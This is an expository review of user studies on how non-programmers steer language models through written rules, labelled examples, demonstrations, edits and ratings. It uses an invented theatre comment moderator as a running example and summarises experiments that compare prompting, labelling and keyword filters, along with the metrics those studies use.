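# User Studies of Steering Language Models by Written Rules and by Examples

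## Ways to steer a model and how studies measure success

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or word fragment at a time. The companies that build these models do most of the work of shaping their behaviour, with large teams and a great deal of data. People such as shopkeepers, teachers and volunteer moderators can also steer a model on a much smaller scale, getting it to behave as they want on their own tasks. They can do this without knowing how to program, by writing down what they want, showing the model examples, correcting its output or rating it.

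Researchers who study this kind of steering ask how closely the model's behaviour matches what the person had in mind (fit), how much work the steering took (effort), and whether the person can predict what the model will do (foresight).

An invented example helps distinguish the methods. Nora runs the comment page of a small theatre. She wants a model to reject incoming comments that insult somebody and publish the rest, including harsh criticism. It should publish "The second act was the dullest hour of my life" but reject "The lead actor is a fat fraud." Whenever the model rejects a comment, it also writes the commenter a short reply.

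### Five forms of input

The most obvious way for Nora to steer the model is to write a rule, a sentence in ordinary language describing how the model should behave: "Reject comments that insult a person, but publish criticism of the production, however harsh." A written rule usually reaches the model as prompt text. Nora types hers into the system prompt, the text that a model receives before a conversation starts and that sets how it should behave. This doesn't change the model itself, and deleting the sentence undoes the steering. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe this as a common solution but doubt that it is enough, because users may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them.

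Written rules, or principles, can also steer a model through retraining, which changes the numerical parameters that determine its output. A set of such rules is called a constitution, and the best-known procedure for training on one is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. A model answers a range of potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. A new model then trains on the revisions. In a later phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and these choices provide the signal for further training. Nora's sentence would shape the model only through these many small judgements about what the sentence requires.

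Some filters use cruder rules based on keywords. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) built a tool in which a user lists phrases, and the software removes any comment that contains the right combination of them. Nora might list insulting words under one condition and the names of her actors under another. A language model can suggest more phrases, but it doesn't decide which comments to remove. These keyword rules differ from written rules, although studies of filters often call both "rules".

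Nora can create labelled examples by marking each of last season's comments "publish" or "reject" instead of describing insults. She can paste a few of them into the prompt as few-shot examples, and the model continues the pattern without any retraining. Or she can use them to train a separate classifier, a smaller program that only sorts comments into those two groups. The labelling tool that Wang and colleagues built trains a classifier. One component turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical method uses those numbers to estimate how likely the user is to want the comment removed. The tool then selects the comments with estimates closest to one half for the user to label, because those labels are the most informative. Choosing examples this way is called active learning.

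A demonstration is an output that Nora writes herself to show what the model should have produced. Faced with the "fat fraud" comment, she might write: "We don't publish remarks about an actor's body. If you disliked his performance, tell us why." The model can be given this as a few-shot example, or retrained on it so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Ordinary retraining may need about a thousand demonstrations, which is a lot for one person to write. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for people who supply fewer than ten. The model writes its own replies to the same comments, and the method assumes that Nora would prefer hers to all of them. Each demonstration then yields many pairs of a better and a worse reply, and the model is trained on these pairs.

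Nora will often find it easier to edit a reply than to write one. If the model drafts "Your comment breaks our rules" and she changes it to "Your comment insults Mr Hale, so we won't publish it", her edit is evidence of a preference she has not put into words. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) use a language model to infer a short description of the preference behind such an edit (here perhaps "specific, names the reason"). The system stores the description and adds it to the prompt in similar cases. This requires no retraining, and Nora can read and correct the inferred preference.

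Edits can also steer a model through retraining. Misra and colleagues distinguish three ways to use them: training can treat the edited reply as a demonstration to imitate, treat it only as better than the draft, or aim to reduce the amount of editing. The choice matters when Nora is in a hurry and fixes only the worst parts of a bad draft, because her edited version is better than the draft but still not something she would want the model to copy.

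Finally, Nora can leave the writing to the model and rate what it produces. A rating may be a score, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two replies. Choices between replies usually reach the model through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every reply a number, with higher numbers for the replies that people chose. The standard formula makes the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores a and b:

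P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two replies with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has a probability of about 0.73. The language model is then trained to produce replies that score higher. Each choice takes Nora a moment, but it shows only which reply she thinks is better, not why. Shaikh and colleagues say this method usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which they consider infeasible to collect from one user.

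The form of an input is separate from the route by which it reaches a model. A label can go into a prompt or a classifier, and an edit can become a sentence or a change of parameters. An experiment that compares labels with written prompts therefore tends to compare two mechanisms as well, and a difference in the results may come from the form of input or from the mechanism.

### Why rules and examples can both be ambiguous

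None of these inputs fully captures what Nora wants. Written rules, for example, can be ambiguous. He et al. discuss the rule "minimize harm", which a model could apply only to physical harm or also to emotional and reputational harm, and they point out that a model might switch between the two readings unpredictably. Nora's rule has the same problem. "Whoever wrote this script should be ashamed" is harsh criticism of the production, but it can also fairly be read as an insult to the playwright. Her rule doesn't settle how to treat such a comment, and she may not have decided herself.

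Examples can be ambiguous too, because a label on a comment gives the verdict but not the reason for it. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) use the term "task ambiguity" for cases where more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples provided. If someone marks one of their sentences, "The dog is in the meadow", with an X, the X may mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor location. Resolving this takes a sentence with only one of the two features, such as one about a dog in a kitchen, because more sentences with both would fit either reading.

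This could easily happen to Nora. Suppose every comment she rejected contains a swear word and no comment she published does. Her labels then fit "reject insults" and "reject swearing" equally well, and a classifier that learned to detect swearing would reproduce all of them. On new comments, it would block a complaint about the seats that contains a swear word and let through a cruel but politely worded remark about an actress. A few well-chosen labels or a sentence of explanation would expose the mistake, but Nora would first have to notice that her labels also fit "reject swearing".

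### Measuring fit

Fit is how closely the steered model's behaviour on new cases matches what the person wanted. The cases must be new because a classifier that had memorised Nora's labels would agree with her perfectly on those comments but might be useless on others. Researchers therefore test on held-out cases, which play no part in the steering. Wang and colleagues had each participant label 100 comments as a personal test set before building any filter. They acknowledge that labelling the comments first may change how a person steers.

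Suppose Nora has labelled 100 held-out comments and considers 35 of them unwanted. Her filter removes 30 comments, including 21 of those 35.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora does not want it | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Nora wants it | 9 | 56 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of removed comments that the filter was right to remove, which is 21 / 30 = 0.70. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught, which is 21 / 35 = 0.60. Low precision means that Nora's page loses legitimate criticism, and low recall means that insults get through. Which is worse depends on Nora's preferences, and two people could reasonably rate the same filter differently.

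Many studies nevertheless want a single number, and they commonly use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.60 / (0.70 + 0.60) ≈ 0.65

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because the ordinary average can give absurd results. A filter that removes everything has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.35, so its ordinary average is 0.675, slightly above the 0.65 for Nora's filter. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two figures and gives the filter that removes everything an F1 of about 0.52.

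Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match Nora's, is misleading in a different way. Her filter gets 77 of 100 decisions right, but a filter that removes nothing would get 65 right. The accuracy of a filter that removes nothing would be even higher if unwanted comments were rarer.

Some studies have the model predict a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) have the model estimate how likely a person is to answer "yes" to a held-out question, and score the probability it gave to her actual answer. An estimate of 0.8 earns 0.8 if she answers "yes" and 0.2 if she answers "no". The model gets some credit for being unsure when a person's view is hard to guess.

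Prose, such as the replies to Nora's commenters, has no list of right answers to check against, so researchers have people or another model judge which of two replies is closer to what the user wanted. Alternatively, they measure how much the user still has to change.

### Measuring effort and foresight

Effort includes both time and strain. Researchers mostly measure strain by asking people to report it. Many questions come from the NASA-TLX, a 1988 workload questionnaire whose item on mental demand asks how hard a person had to think. Li and colleagues used this question with a scale from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high). Wang and colleagues used four items from the questionnaire, covering mental demand, time pressure, effort and stress, with a five-point scale of agreement. A "4" in one study is therefore not comparable to a "4" in the other. Even within a study, people differ in what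 they consider hard.

Time is easier to measure, but experimenters often fix it in advance. Wang and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes with each tool, not counting time spent waiting for the software, and Li and colleagues allowed five minutes of interaction. A time limit lets a study compare the fit each method achieves in the same amount of time, but the study cannot show how long people would have continued without the limit, or whether a method that starts slowly would later have overtaken the others. Wang and colleagues recorded the state of the filter every 30 seconds, which at least shows whether it was still improving when time ran out.

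A third measure, used for edits, is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's draft into the user's version. Gao and colleagues treat a larger distance as a sign of more effort. This is reasonable on average but can be badly wrong in a given case, since a user may spend ten minutes finding one tactful word. Li and colleagues also combine effort and fit in a single objective that trades one against the other.

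Foresight is how accurately a person predicts what the model she has steered will do. An experimenter could measure it by showing Nora new comments, asking whether her filter will remove each one, and comparing her answers with what the filter does. Foresight is separate from fit. If Nora knows that her filter removes anything containing a swear word, she can predict it well and still be dissatisfied with it.

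People can get a high foresight score without understanding the filter. In the table above, Nora's filter keeps 70 of the 100 comments, so someone who always predicts "keep" is right 70 times. If Nora ignores the filter and predicts her own verdict on each comment, she is right 77 times, because the filter agrees with her that often. Only a score above 77 would suggest that she knows where her filter goes wrong.

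Studies of steering more often use weaker measures of understanding than whether users can predict a model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they felt they understood how their classifier worked, and had them explain one comment it had wrongly removed and one it had wrongly kept. Explaining a mistake after seeing it is much easier than predicting it, and people may feel they understand a classifier when they don't.

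### Basic terms of study design

In a within-subjects design, each participant tries every condition. Wang and colleagues, for example, had every participant use all three of their tools, in random order so that practice and fatigue would not favour one of them. In a between-subjects design, each participant tries only one condition, so using one method can't affect how they respond to another, but differences between the groups can distort the comparison. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned tests from patterns the researchers noticed afterwards.

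## Experiments on teaching people and programs by telling or showing

Experiments with human learners let psychologists compare telling with showing without also comparing two mechanisms. If one group receives words and another watches examples, both groups learn with a human mind, so a difference in what they learn is easier to trace to the way they were taught.

### Teaching by chat or by demonstration

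Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, had pairs of people play an online game. The learner moved an avatar around a screen with a cluster of five coloured shapes in each corner. Each shape was worth plus or minus one point, and only the teacher could see which. In each round, the learner had 30 seconds to study the screen and eight seconds to collect shapes while the teacher watched. Teachers in the language condition then typed chat messages, which learners couldn't answer, while teachers in the demonstration condition replayed the level as the learner watched. A demonstration here is therefore a few seconds of play, not a written reply like Nora's. After ten rounds, learners gave the value of every kind of object, and the number of correct answers measured how much they had learned.

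The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds. A rule determined which kinds earned a point. The researchers varied the rule's Boolean complexity, roughly the number of terms in the shortest logical formula that expresses it. "Blue objects are good" needs one term, "Solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good" needs four, and the hardest rules needed six. One of these hardest rules would reward the hollow pink square and every triangle except the hollow blue one.

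The researchers preregistered their sample size and planned analyses, and 208 pairs (416 people) finished the game. Learners did worse on complex rules in both conditions, but demonstration learners fell off faster. The fitted equation was:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.38m − 0.29(c − 3.67) + 0.11m(c − 3.67)

Here m is 1 for language and −1 for demonstration, c is the complexity of the rule (1, 4 or 6), and 3.67 is the average complexity. By this equation, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, about 2.3 times as high for the intermediate rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Demonstration was therefore nearly as effective as language when the rule depended on a single feature.

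Demonstration learners also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and miss the exceptions, much as Nora's classifier could learn "reject swearing" from her labels. The evidence for this difference between conditions is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have deliberately taught a simplified rule that was enough to score well.

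A second preregistered experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language did better. Sumers and colleagues suspected that words such as "hollow" and "pink" helped because they name features that recur on every level. They used only the simple and intermediate rules, and hid colour, shape and fill from some teachers, who saw only the objects' positions and values. Chat teachers who could not see these features referred to particular objects instead, by position ("top left") or by what the learner had just collected. Such messages are of little use on the next level, where the objects are different. These teachers sent more text than those who could see the features, but their learners learned less. Even with the simplest rules, their learners had lower total scores than learners in either demonstration condition.

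The loss barely affected demonstration teachers. Most of them played as well as they could, which doesn't require knowing what the learner sees, and 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score.

With intermediate rules, chat teachers and their learners both rated the game easy when the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. In the demonstration conditions, teachers found the game easy and learners found it hard. Demonstrating saved teachers work partly because it left learners to figure out the rule.

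### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had already tested what happens when the teacher can't see what the learner sees, using an earlier version of the game. Its objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Shape showed whether an object was good, worthless or bad (circles, triangles and squares respectively), and colour showed how good or bad. All teachers saw the values, but only some of them also saw the learner's shapes and colours. The study compared 164 pairs across four teaching conditions and added 111 people who played alone. The pairs' mean final scores were:

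| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone averaged 59 when they couldn't see the values and 168 when they could. Chat from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours thus didn't help on average. Chat pairs scored 41 points less when the teacher couldn't see them, whereas demonstration pairs scored 7 points more. The researchers had predicted this interaction, a difference of 48 points between the two changes, and it was statistically significant.

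This is what Sumers and colleagues mean when they call demonstration more robust. Language had a different advantage, which the average scores don't show. The researchers used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much weight that person gave to every colour, shape and colour-shape combination. Demonstration learners gave more weight to circles in general, which was correct but rough. Only learners whose chat teachers could see the features gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. A teacher who collects three circles and scores 18 shows that circles are good, but the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2, which a chat teacher could state exactly.

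In this game the extra exactness didn't raise scores. The two groups whose teachers could see everything averaged 100 and 98. Chat teachers often named the best objects at once and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. A replay has no such gaps, because the teacher has to deal with every object in the chosen corner. The researchers suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first and then giving specific corrections in words, but they didn't test this.

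Learners could not reply in either game, so they could not ask what a teacher meant by "the first one". Some of the chat pairs that failed might have succeeded if they could have had a conversation. The 2023 paper also points out that people commonly teach music, dance and cooking by demonstration even though those fields have rich vocabularies, and logical rules about coloured shapes may favour language.

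### Conveying a pattern by examples alone

Most demonstration teachers in these games were doing the task well rather than choosing what to show. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe teaching in which the teacher picks the example that best separates the intended concept from the alternatives, and the learner assumes the teacher is doing so. That assumption lets the learner infer more from the same example. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, tested a program that makes this assumption about its user.

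A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, 1\*0{1} matches any number of 1s followed by a single 0, such as "0", "10" and "110". Participants saw a target pattern and had to convey it to a program, called a synthesizer, by typing strings of 0s and 1s. After each string, the program displayed its current guess. Half of the 30 participants could enter only strings that the pattern should match (positive examples), while the others could also enter strings that it should not match (counter-examples). Everyone conveyed the same targets to two synthesizers without knowing which was which.

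The literal synthesizer finds all the patterns that are consistent with the examples and picks one at random. The pragmatic synthesizer also considers which examples a cooperative user would have chosen for each pattern. Vaithilingam and colleagues explain the idea with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. A speaker has to point out a face with one word: "none", "glasses" or "hat". The calculation has three steps:

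1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. On hearing "hat", this listener is certain.
2. A speaker who means the face with both items will therefore favour "hat". If speakers choose words in proportion to how well the literal listener would understand them, this one says "hat" with probability 2/3 and "glasses" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the face with only glasses always says "glasses".
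3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from these probabilities. "Glasses" is three times as likely to come from a speaker who means the face with only glasses, so that face gets a probability of 3/4.

The same reasoning applies to strings. "0000" and "0010" fit both "ends in 0" and "any string", so the literal synthesizer doesn't favor either pattern. But a user who meant "any string" could easily have typed one that ends in 1. In the paper's worked example with four possible patterns, the pragmatic calculation gives "ends in 0" a probability of about 0.66 and "any string" about 0.34.

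| | Literal synthesizer | Pragmatic synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with positive examples only | 29 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Tasks completed with counter-examples allowed | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Median number of examples per task | 5 | 2 |

Counter-examples made the literal synthesizer almost as reliable as the pragmatic one, but participants disliked having to find them. Given the choice, they typed more than twice as many positive examples as counter-examples. One participant said that the pragmatic synthesizer needed only "the most clear-cut positive examples", while the literal one required thinking of many negative ones. Participants may have preferred positive examples because they only had to read the target pattern and write a string that fit it. To find a useful counter-example, they also had to work out how the synthesizer's wrong guess differed from the target, then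 write a string that the guess accepted and the target rejected.

The study doesn't measure this difficulty separately. Participants reported significantly less mental demand with the pragmatic synthesizer, but it also needed fewer examples and failed less often, either of which could make a task feel easier. The evidence about counter-examples comes from what participants did and said while working. One participant enjoyed the challenge of finding them.

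Five participants also mistakenly blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer kept guessing wrong, although all five conveyed the same target to the pragmatic one. Someone in Nora's position could likewise blame her labels when the problem is how the program interprets them.

The size of the pragmatic advantage depends on an artificial setting. The pragmatic program chose among only 350 patterns, few enough to run its calculation over all of them, and the program it was compared with chose at random among the patterns that fitted the examples. A practical synthesizer would usually rank the candidates, often by preferring the shortest, but here the shortest pattern accepted every string and would always have been chosen. Most participants were graduate students, though 17 of the 30 had less than a year's experience with regular expressions.

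### What carries over to language models

Programs can also learn from free-form teaching. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used a similar game but replaced the human learner with programs that infer a teacher's preferences from chat messages. The best of three programs came close to human learners. When people taught each other, 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism of what the learner had just done, and only 34% contained a description of which features were good or bad, so much of this "telling" was closer to a rating than to a written rule. More recently, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used a pretrained language model to interpret advice in ten video games and found that advice sped up learning for both people and programs.

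Like people, language models seem to prefer simple rules. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, gave language models 20 labelled examples of an invented word for a quantity and asked them to label another case. The largest model's accuracy fell from 90% on the simplest concepts to 74% on the most complex. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that when the examples fitted both a simple and a complex rule, GPT-4 applied the simple one. However, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the order of difficulty of a classic set of category-learning tasks was different for Claude 2 than for people. These models are all more than two years old, and newer ones may handle complex concepts better. But any model could still infer the wrong rule from a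 few-shot prompt if the examples also fit a simpler rule than the intended one.

Language helped human learners when both players could see the features the words named. A person and a language model share a vocabulary, but a word may not have the effect the person expects. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) found that asking the small model Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made its output more dishonest in 97% of tests. Nora is somewhere between the two kinds of chat teacher, because she can read the comments her model reads but can't see which of their features it connects with "insult".

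Some evidence supports combining words and examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared which components of small language models mattered most when a prompt gave instructions and when it gave examples of the same task. Only four to seven of the 20 most important components were the same in both cases. Activating the internal patterns from both kinds of prompt usually worked better than activating only one. For some models, though, doubling a single pattern worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal. The tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital, and the study didn't test the order that Sumers and colleagues proposed, examples first and then corrections.

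The findings about effort are harder to apply to Nora. Demonstrating was easy in the games because it took eight seconds of play, whereas Nora would have to compose a reply. Labelling a comment is quicker, and some participants in the filter study by Wang, Yurechko and colleagues preferred it when they couldn't put what they wanted into words. But the teachers in these experiments already knew the right answers, because the game displayed the values and the regular-expression study displayed the target, while Nora has to work out what she wants as she goes.

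A program also cannot safely assume that she chose her examples to be informative. If she labels whatever comments the tool selects, the selection reflects the tool's uncertainty, and a pragmatic learner that treated it as her choice would infer intentions she never had.

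## A direct comparison of labelling, rule writing and prompting

The filter study by Wang and colleagues put 37 people with no programming experience in almost the same position as Nora. Each person built a personal filter for YouTube comments in three ways: by labelling comments, by writing keyword rules and by writing instructions to GPT-4. Unlike the teachers in the coloured-shapes games, they had to decide for themselves which answers were right.

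### Three tools for the same job

Participants first labelled the 100 comments in their personal test sets, then spent 15 minutes with each tool, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers scored the 30-second snapshots of each filter against those labels.

Participants had read and judged 100 comments before they wrote a prompt. Someone setting up a filter at home may not have read any, and would probably write a worse prompt.

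The numbers that the labelling tool computed for each comment formed a sentence embedding, in which comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. The statistical method that learned from the labels was Naive Bayes. It works out the odds that a comment should go by multiplying:

odds of removal = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The prior odds are the number of comments the person has marked for removal divided by the number marked to keep. Each r is how common one feature of the new comment is among the removed comments divided by how common it is among the kept ones. If a feature is three times as common among the removed comments, its r is 3. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent. If two such features always occur together, they are one piece of evidence and should triple the odds, but Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by nine. Assuming independence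 lets the method learn from few labels, but its estimates are crude and often overconfident.

The keyword tool did not learn and only matched phrases the participant had listed. The prompting tool sent instructions to a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which decided whether each comment matched them. Wang and colleagues call the keyword conditions "rules" and the instructions to GPT-4 "prompts", so Nora's sentence about insults would be a prompt in their study, not a rule.

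### What prompting did better

At the end of the 15 minutes, prompting had the highest recall and the highest F1. The average differences were:

| | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting minus labelling | 0.205 | 0.141 |
| Prompting minus keyword rules | 0.232 | 0.105 |

Keyword rules had higher precision than labelling, by 0.097. Accuracy did not differ between the three tools.

Nora considers 35 of her 100 test comments unwanted, so a recall advantage of this size would mean catching seven or eight more of them, which is a substantial gain. But recall doesn't count the wanted comments that a filter removes by mistake. If prompting had caught more unwanted comments without removing more wanted ones, its accuracy should have been higher too.

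F1 can rise while accuracy stays the same. Nora's earlier filter removed 21 unwanted comments and 9 wanted ones, and got 77 of 100 decisions right. Suppose another filter removes 29 unwanted comments and 17 wanted ones. It also gets 77 right, because it catches eight more insults but removes eight more pieces of fair criticism. Its F1 is about 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the first filter, because F1 does not count wanted comments that a filter correctly keeps. The second filter is better if Nora's main worry is insults, but she should keep the first, despite its lower F1, if she would rather publish a few insults than silence a critic.

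Some of the gap in recall may also come from how readily each tool removed comments. Naive Bayes gives each comment a probability of being unwanted, so lowering the cut-off for removal, for example from 0.5 to 0.3, would catch more unwanted comments but also remove more wanted ones. Keyword rules have no cut-off to adjust. They miss any insult whose words aren't on the list, which probably explains their low recall, but a comment that contains the listed words is more likely to be one the person meant to remove.

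Prompting was also quick. Participants' prompts reached 95% of their peak F1 within the first five of their 15 minutes.

### Why there was no favourite

Participants' rankings of the three tools produced no overall favourite, despite prompting's scores. Their reasons depended largely on what they were trying to filter.

Labelling suited preferences that people could recognise but not describe. Nora may be sure that a certain kind of sarcasm doesn't belong on her page without being able to say how it differs from the sarcasm she enjoys, but she can still mark each comment as it comes up. Keyword rules suited narrow targets with distinctive words. If a rumour about one actor's divorce is filling the page, a rule using his name and the word "divorce" will catch most of it, and she'll know exactly why a comment disappeared. Prompting suited general preferences that were easy to state in a sentence,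 such as "remove personal insults", where a list of words would never be complete.

A person can have all three kinds of preference about the same page, and may move from one to another. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that people tend to start with a vague intuition, and at that stage they find it easier to judge examples than to describe a category. After using a filter for a while, they know what it gets wrong and would rather state the correction once than label another dozen comments that show the same mistake.

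Labelling was at least fast. Participants reviewed about 133 comments with the labelling tool, 127 with keyword rules and only 53 with prompting. That is one comment every seven seconds for labelling and one every 17 seconds for prompting, so the people who wrote prompts saw much less of what their filter was doing.

### The trouble with refining a prompt

Participants struggled to refine their filters with all three tools, but the problem stood out most with prompting, because they had a decent filter almost at once and then couldn't improve it much.

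People who build whole social media feeds by description have a similar experience. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a tool that turns written descriptions into Bluesky feeds. Participants found the first step "very quick and empowering", but maintaining the feed took considerably more effort, and not all of them wanted to keep editing. One reason is that people don't foresee the cases their descriptions leave open, which *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found.

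*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested refinement more strictly. Twenty participants, nearly all of them graduate students familiar with language models, wrote prompts that made GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. The prompts could include background information, rules for each rating and labelled examples. Participants reviewed the model's ratings and revised their prompts at least four times. They rated 50 tweets themselves only at the end, and the researchers used these ratings to score every version of the prompt.

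Average accuracy rose from 0.542 for the first prompt to 0.553 for the fourth revision. Nine people improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. The average squared error, which also accounts for how far off each rating was, rose slightly from 0.782 to 0.810.

This result is more discouraging than it may look, because the scoring should have favoured the later prompts. Participants' ideas of what counted as "negative" or "extremely negative" could change while they worked, and every prompt was scored against their final 50 ratings, which reflected the ideas they ended up with. Participants wrote the later prompts when their views were closest to those final ideas, but these prompts still did no better in most cases.

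The task was harder than filtering because a prompt had to predict one of five ratings instead of one of two, and it was very subjective. Agreement between participants, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged only 0.25. People may also have rated the final tweets inconsistently, which would limit any prompt's score. But one study collected its test labels at the start of the session and the other at the end, and they found similar results, so the order of the steps probably didn't cause the plateau.

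He and colleagues also varied how much feedback participants received. Six of the ten people who saw 50 rated tweets per round had improved by the end, compared with three of the ten who saw only 10. The groups are too small to settle the question, but the difference fits with the filter study, where people reviewed few comments while prompting. Someone who checks only ten ratings can easily fix an obvious mistake and miss new ones that the fix causes elsewhere.

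Explanations from the model didn't help. Only two of the eight participants who saw GPT-4o's reasons for its ratings improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't see them. Those who saw the reasons also changed their rules less, and their final ratings agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.33, compared with 0.19). He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to adopt the model's view instead of steering the model towards their own.

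There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The group with explanations started from a higher accuracy, 0.590 against 0.510, so it had less room to improve. The researchers attributed this difference to chance, since participants wrote their first prompts before seeing any explanations. But the starting accuracy was based on ratings that participants made at the end, after seeing many explanations. If the explanations had moved their judgements closer to GPT-4o's, even their first prompts would have scored higher. Also, two people assigned to see explanations had switched them off, and the researchers counted both in the group without explanations.

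### Word lists and examples inside prompts

In response to the plateau, some participants in the filter study pasted comments that GPT-4 had judged wrongly into their prompts as examples. Others wrote prompts that resembled keyword rules, with lists of words or topics to catch. These participants were using a tool meant for describing what they wanted to do labelling and rule writing instead.

Suppose Nora's filter publishes "Whoever wrote this script should be ashamed", and she wants to remove it. She could change "insult a person" to "insult or demean a person", but she can't tell what else that would remove. Quoting the comment in the prompt, or adding "ashamed" to a list of words, fixes this mistake and seems not to affect other comments. The same prompt could also classify the same comment differently from one run to the next, which frustrated people and made it hard to learn from an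 edit, since the result might have changed without it.

It is less clear whether such additions help in general. *Prompting in the Dark* let people combine rules with examples from the start, and most of them still made no progress. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a test without human participants, in which a model received the written definition of a criterion either alone or with lists of examples that did and did not satisfy it. Adding examples raised a measure of how much of the criterion the model recovered only from 0.046 to 0.048 bits, and no method of choosing them did better than picking them arbitrarily. Nora's pasted comment differs from those examples because she adds it after the filter has just got it wrong. It may well fix that case and similar ones, even if examples on average add little to a good definition.

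### Did the input or the learner make the difference?

In the filter study, prompting scored higher than labelling on recall and F1, but the difference could come from the form of input, the system that used it, or both. Participants' labels trained Naive Bayes, while their prompts instructed GPT-4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of input had its own underlying system.

The two learners started with very different amounts of knowledge. GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text before the participant typed anything, so it already had a workable notion of an insult. A sentence from Nora only has to point to that notion and adjust it, while the other learner had to build one from her labels on about 133 cases. The sentence embeddings helped somewhat, because they also come from a model trained on a lot of text, but a method that multiplies ratios can make only limited use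 of them.

Four combinations would be needed to separate the two influences:

| | Naive Bayes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person labels comments | tested | not tested |
| Person writes a prompt | not tested | tested |

Researchers could easily fill the upper right cell by putting each participant's labelled comments into a prompt as few-shot examples and having GPT-4 classify the test comments. For the lower left cell, they could use GPT-4 with the participant's prompt to classify a few hundred comments, then train Naive Bayes on the results. If labels did as well as prompts whenever GPT-4 was the learner, the advantage of prompting in the original study would be due to the model rather than to prompting itself. Neither test would need new participants if the original researchers had kept the labels and prompts.

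The choice of learner also matters. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) took classification tasks from 24 published language-processing papers and replaced each paper's classifier with a prompted model. A prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets. Where it wasn't, the usual reason was that a category's name left out a convention the original labellers had followed, much as "insult" leaves out whether playwrights count.

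With 500 labels, the researchers could close most of the remaining gap without retraining the model, by adjusting its cut-offs and searching for better wordings of the question. Training a smaller text model on the same labels worked about as well. Retraining a large language model on them closed almost the whole gap and beat a prompt on its own. These results make it unsafe to conclude from the filter study that labels are a poor way to steer. They don't overturn that study's result, since 500 labels is nearly four times what its participants managed in 15 minutes, and no ordinary users took part in this one.

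*PILOT* (2025) avoids part of the problem. It compares three sets of controls for a social media feed, and the same fixed procedure filters and ranks the posts for all three. A language model helps people turn requests into settings but doesn't score posts. However, each set of controls adds features to the one before, so the study compares fewer controls with more rather than labels with sentences.

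### Comparisons that keep the model the same

No study has yet repeated the whole three-way comparison with a single learner. Two follow-ups from 2025 come close to repeating part of it. Both used one language model throughout and tested whether people who find prompts hard to refine do better when software rewrites the prompt for them.

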